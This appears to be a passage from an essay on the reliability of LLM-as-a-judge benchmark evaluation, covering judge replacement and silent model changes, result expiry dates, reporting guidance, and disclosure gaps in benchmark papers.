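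A team that replaces its judge can also test the new one on the old human-labelled outputs, because the labels describe the outputs and don't depend on the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* says some practitioners' guides already recommend this. The team needs new labels when the tested models change enough that their outputs no longer resemble the old ones, or when the new judge may have seen the labels in training.

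Providers sometimes change a judge without telling its users. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) points out that a provider can redirect a model name to a different model, so two papers that name the same model may have used different ones. Researchers can also forget to record which version they used. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* reports that the researchers didn't record the exact revisions of their main judges in the first round of scoring, but did in a later one. A team can detect some silent changes by having the judge mark the same small labelled set before every evaluation.

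Gilda and Gilda suggest giving every result an expiry date, after which readers should treat it as uncertain until someone repeats the evaluation. They propose weeks for crowd workers' labels, months for a controlled human study and no limit for a formal proof. Expiry dates are useful for unannounced changes, such as leaks and redirected model names. They are less suitable for grading code, which can become outdated in a day if a new model formats its answers differently. Gilda and Gilda revised the format of their own harness's results 13 times in five weeks. A version number on each file would have recorded these revisions, all of which an expiry date set in months would have missed.

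### What current guidance asks for

The network's *Best Practice* guide, from July 2026, places the main responsibility for validation on evaluators each time they use a shared component. It recommends that they check automated scoring against human judgements, use the same graders for all the outputs they compare, and check the grader for bias. It also recommends keeping the judge's logs, the exact version of the code and the scoring settings. The guide does not specify how many outputs people should label, how accurate a judge has to be, or what evaluators with limited resources should do first.

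Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose that evaluators publish a standard file for each run, with fields for the grader's version, the harness, the settings and the date. They had found two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for what was nominally the same model, and after an afternoon of reading they still couldn't tell which to cite. They also scored twelve benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how much of this information they disclosed. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older benchmarks averaged 0.66. One person did all the scoring. Moghadasi and Ghaderi stress that the scores measure disclosure and not whether the results are right, and a run with a complete file could still have a broken grader.

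Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, try to avoid extra paperwork by assembling reports automatically from existing records. Their framework has a group of items on scoring and validation, and the version for researchers shows how the judge was set up. The team deliberately gives no pass or fail marks. Across about 102,000 results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the run. That count covers settings such as temperature (how random the model's output is) and maximum reply length, but not the grader's version, so a result with no missing settings may still have come from an unidentified judge.

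Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. The network recommends comparing early results with published scores, but this is often impossible or relies on a single source. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

Estimating τ would require recording, for each use of a judge, how many outputs people labelled correct, how many they labelled incorrect, and how many of each the judge passed. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's file has no field for these four counts. Adding them would take little space, and every team that validated a judge for its own purposes would then help others work out how far they could rely on its results.
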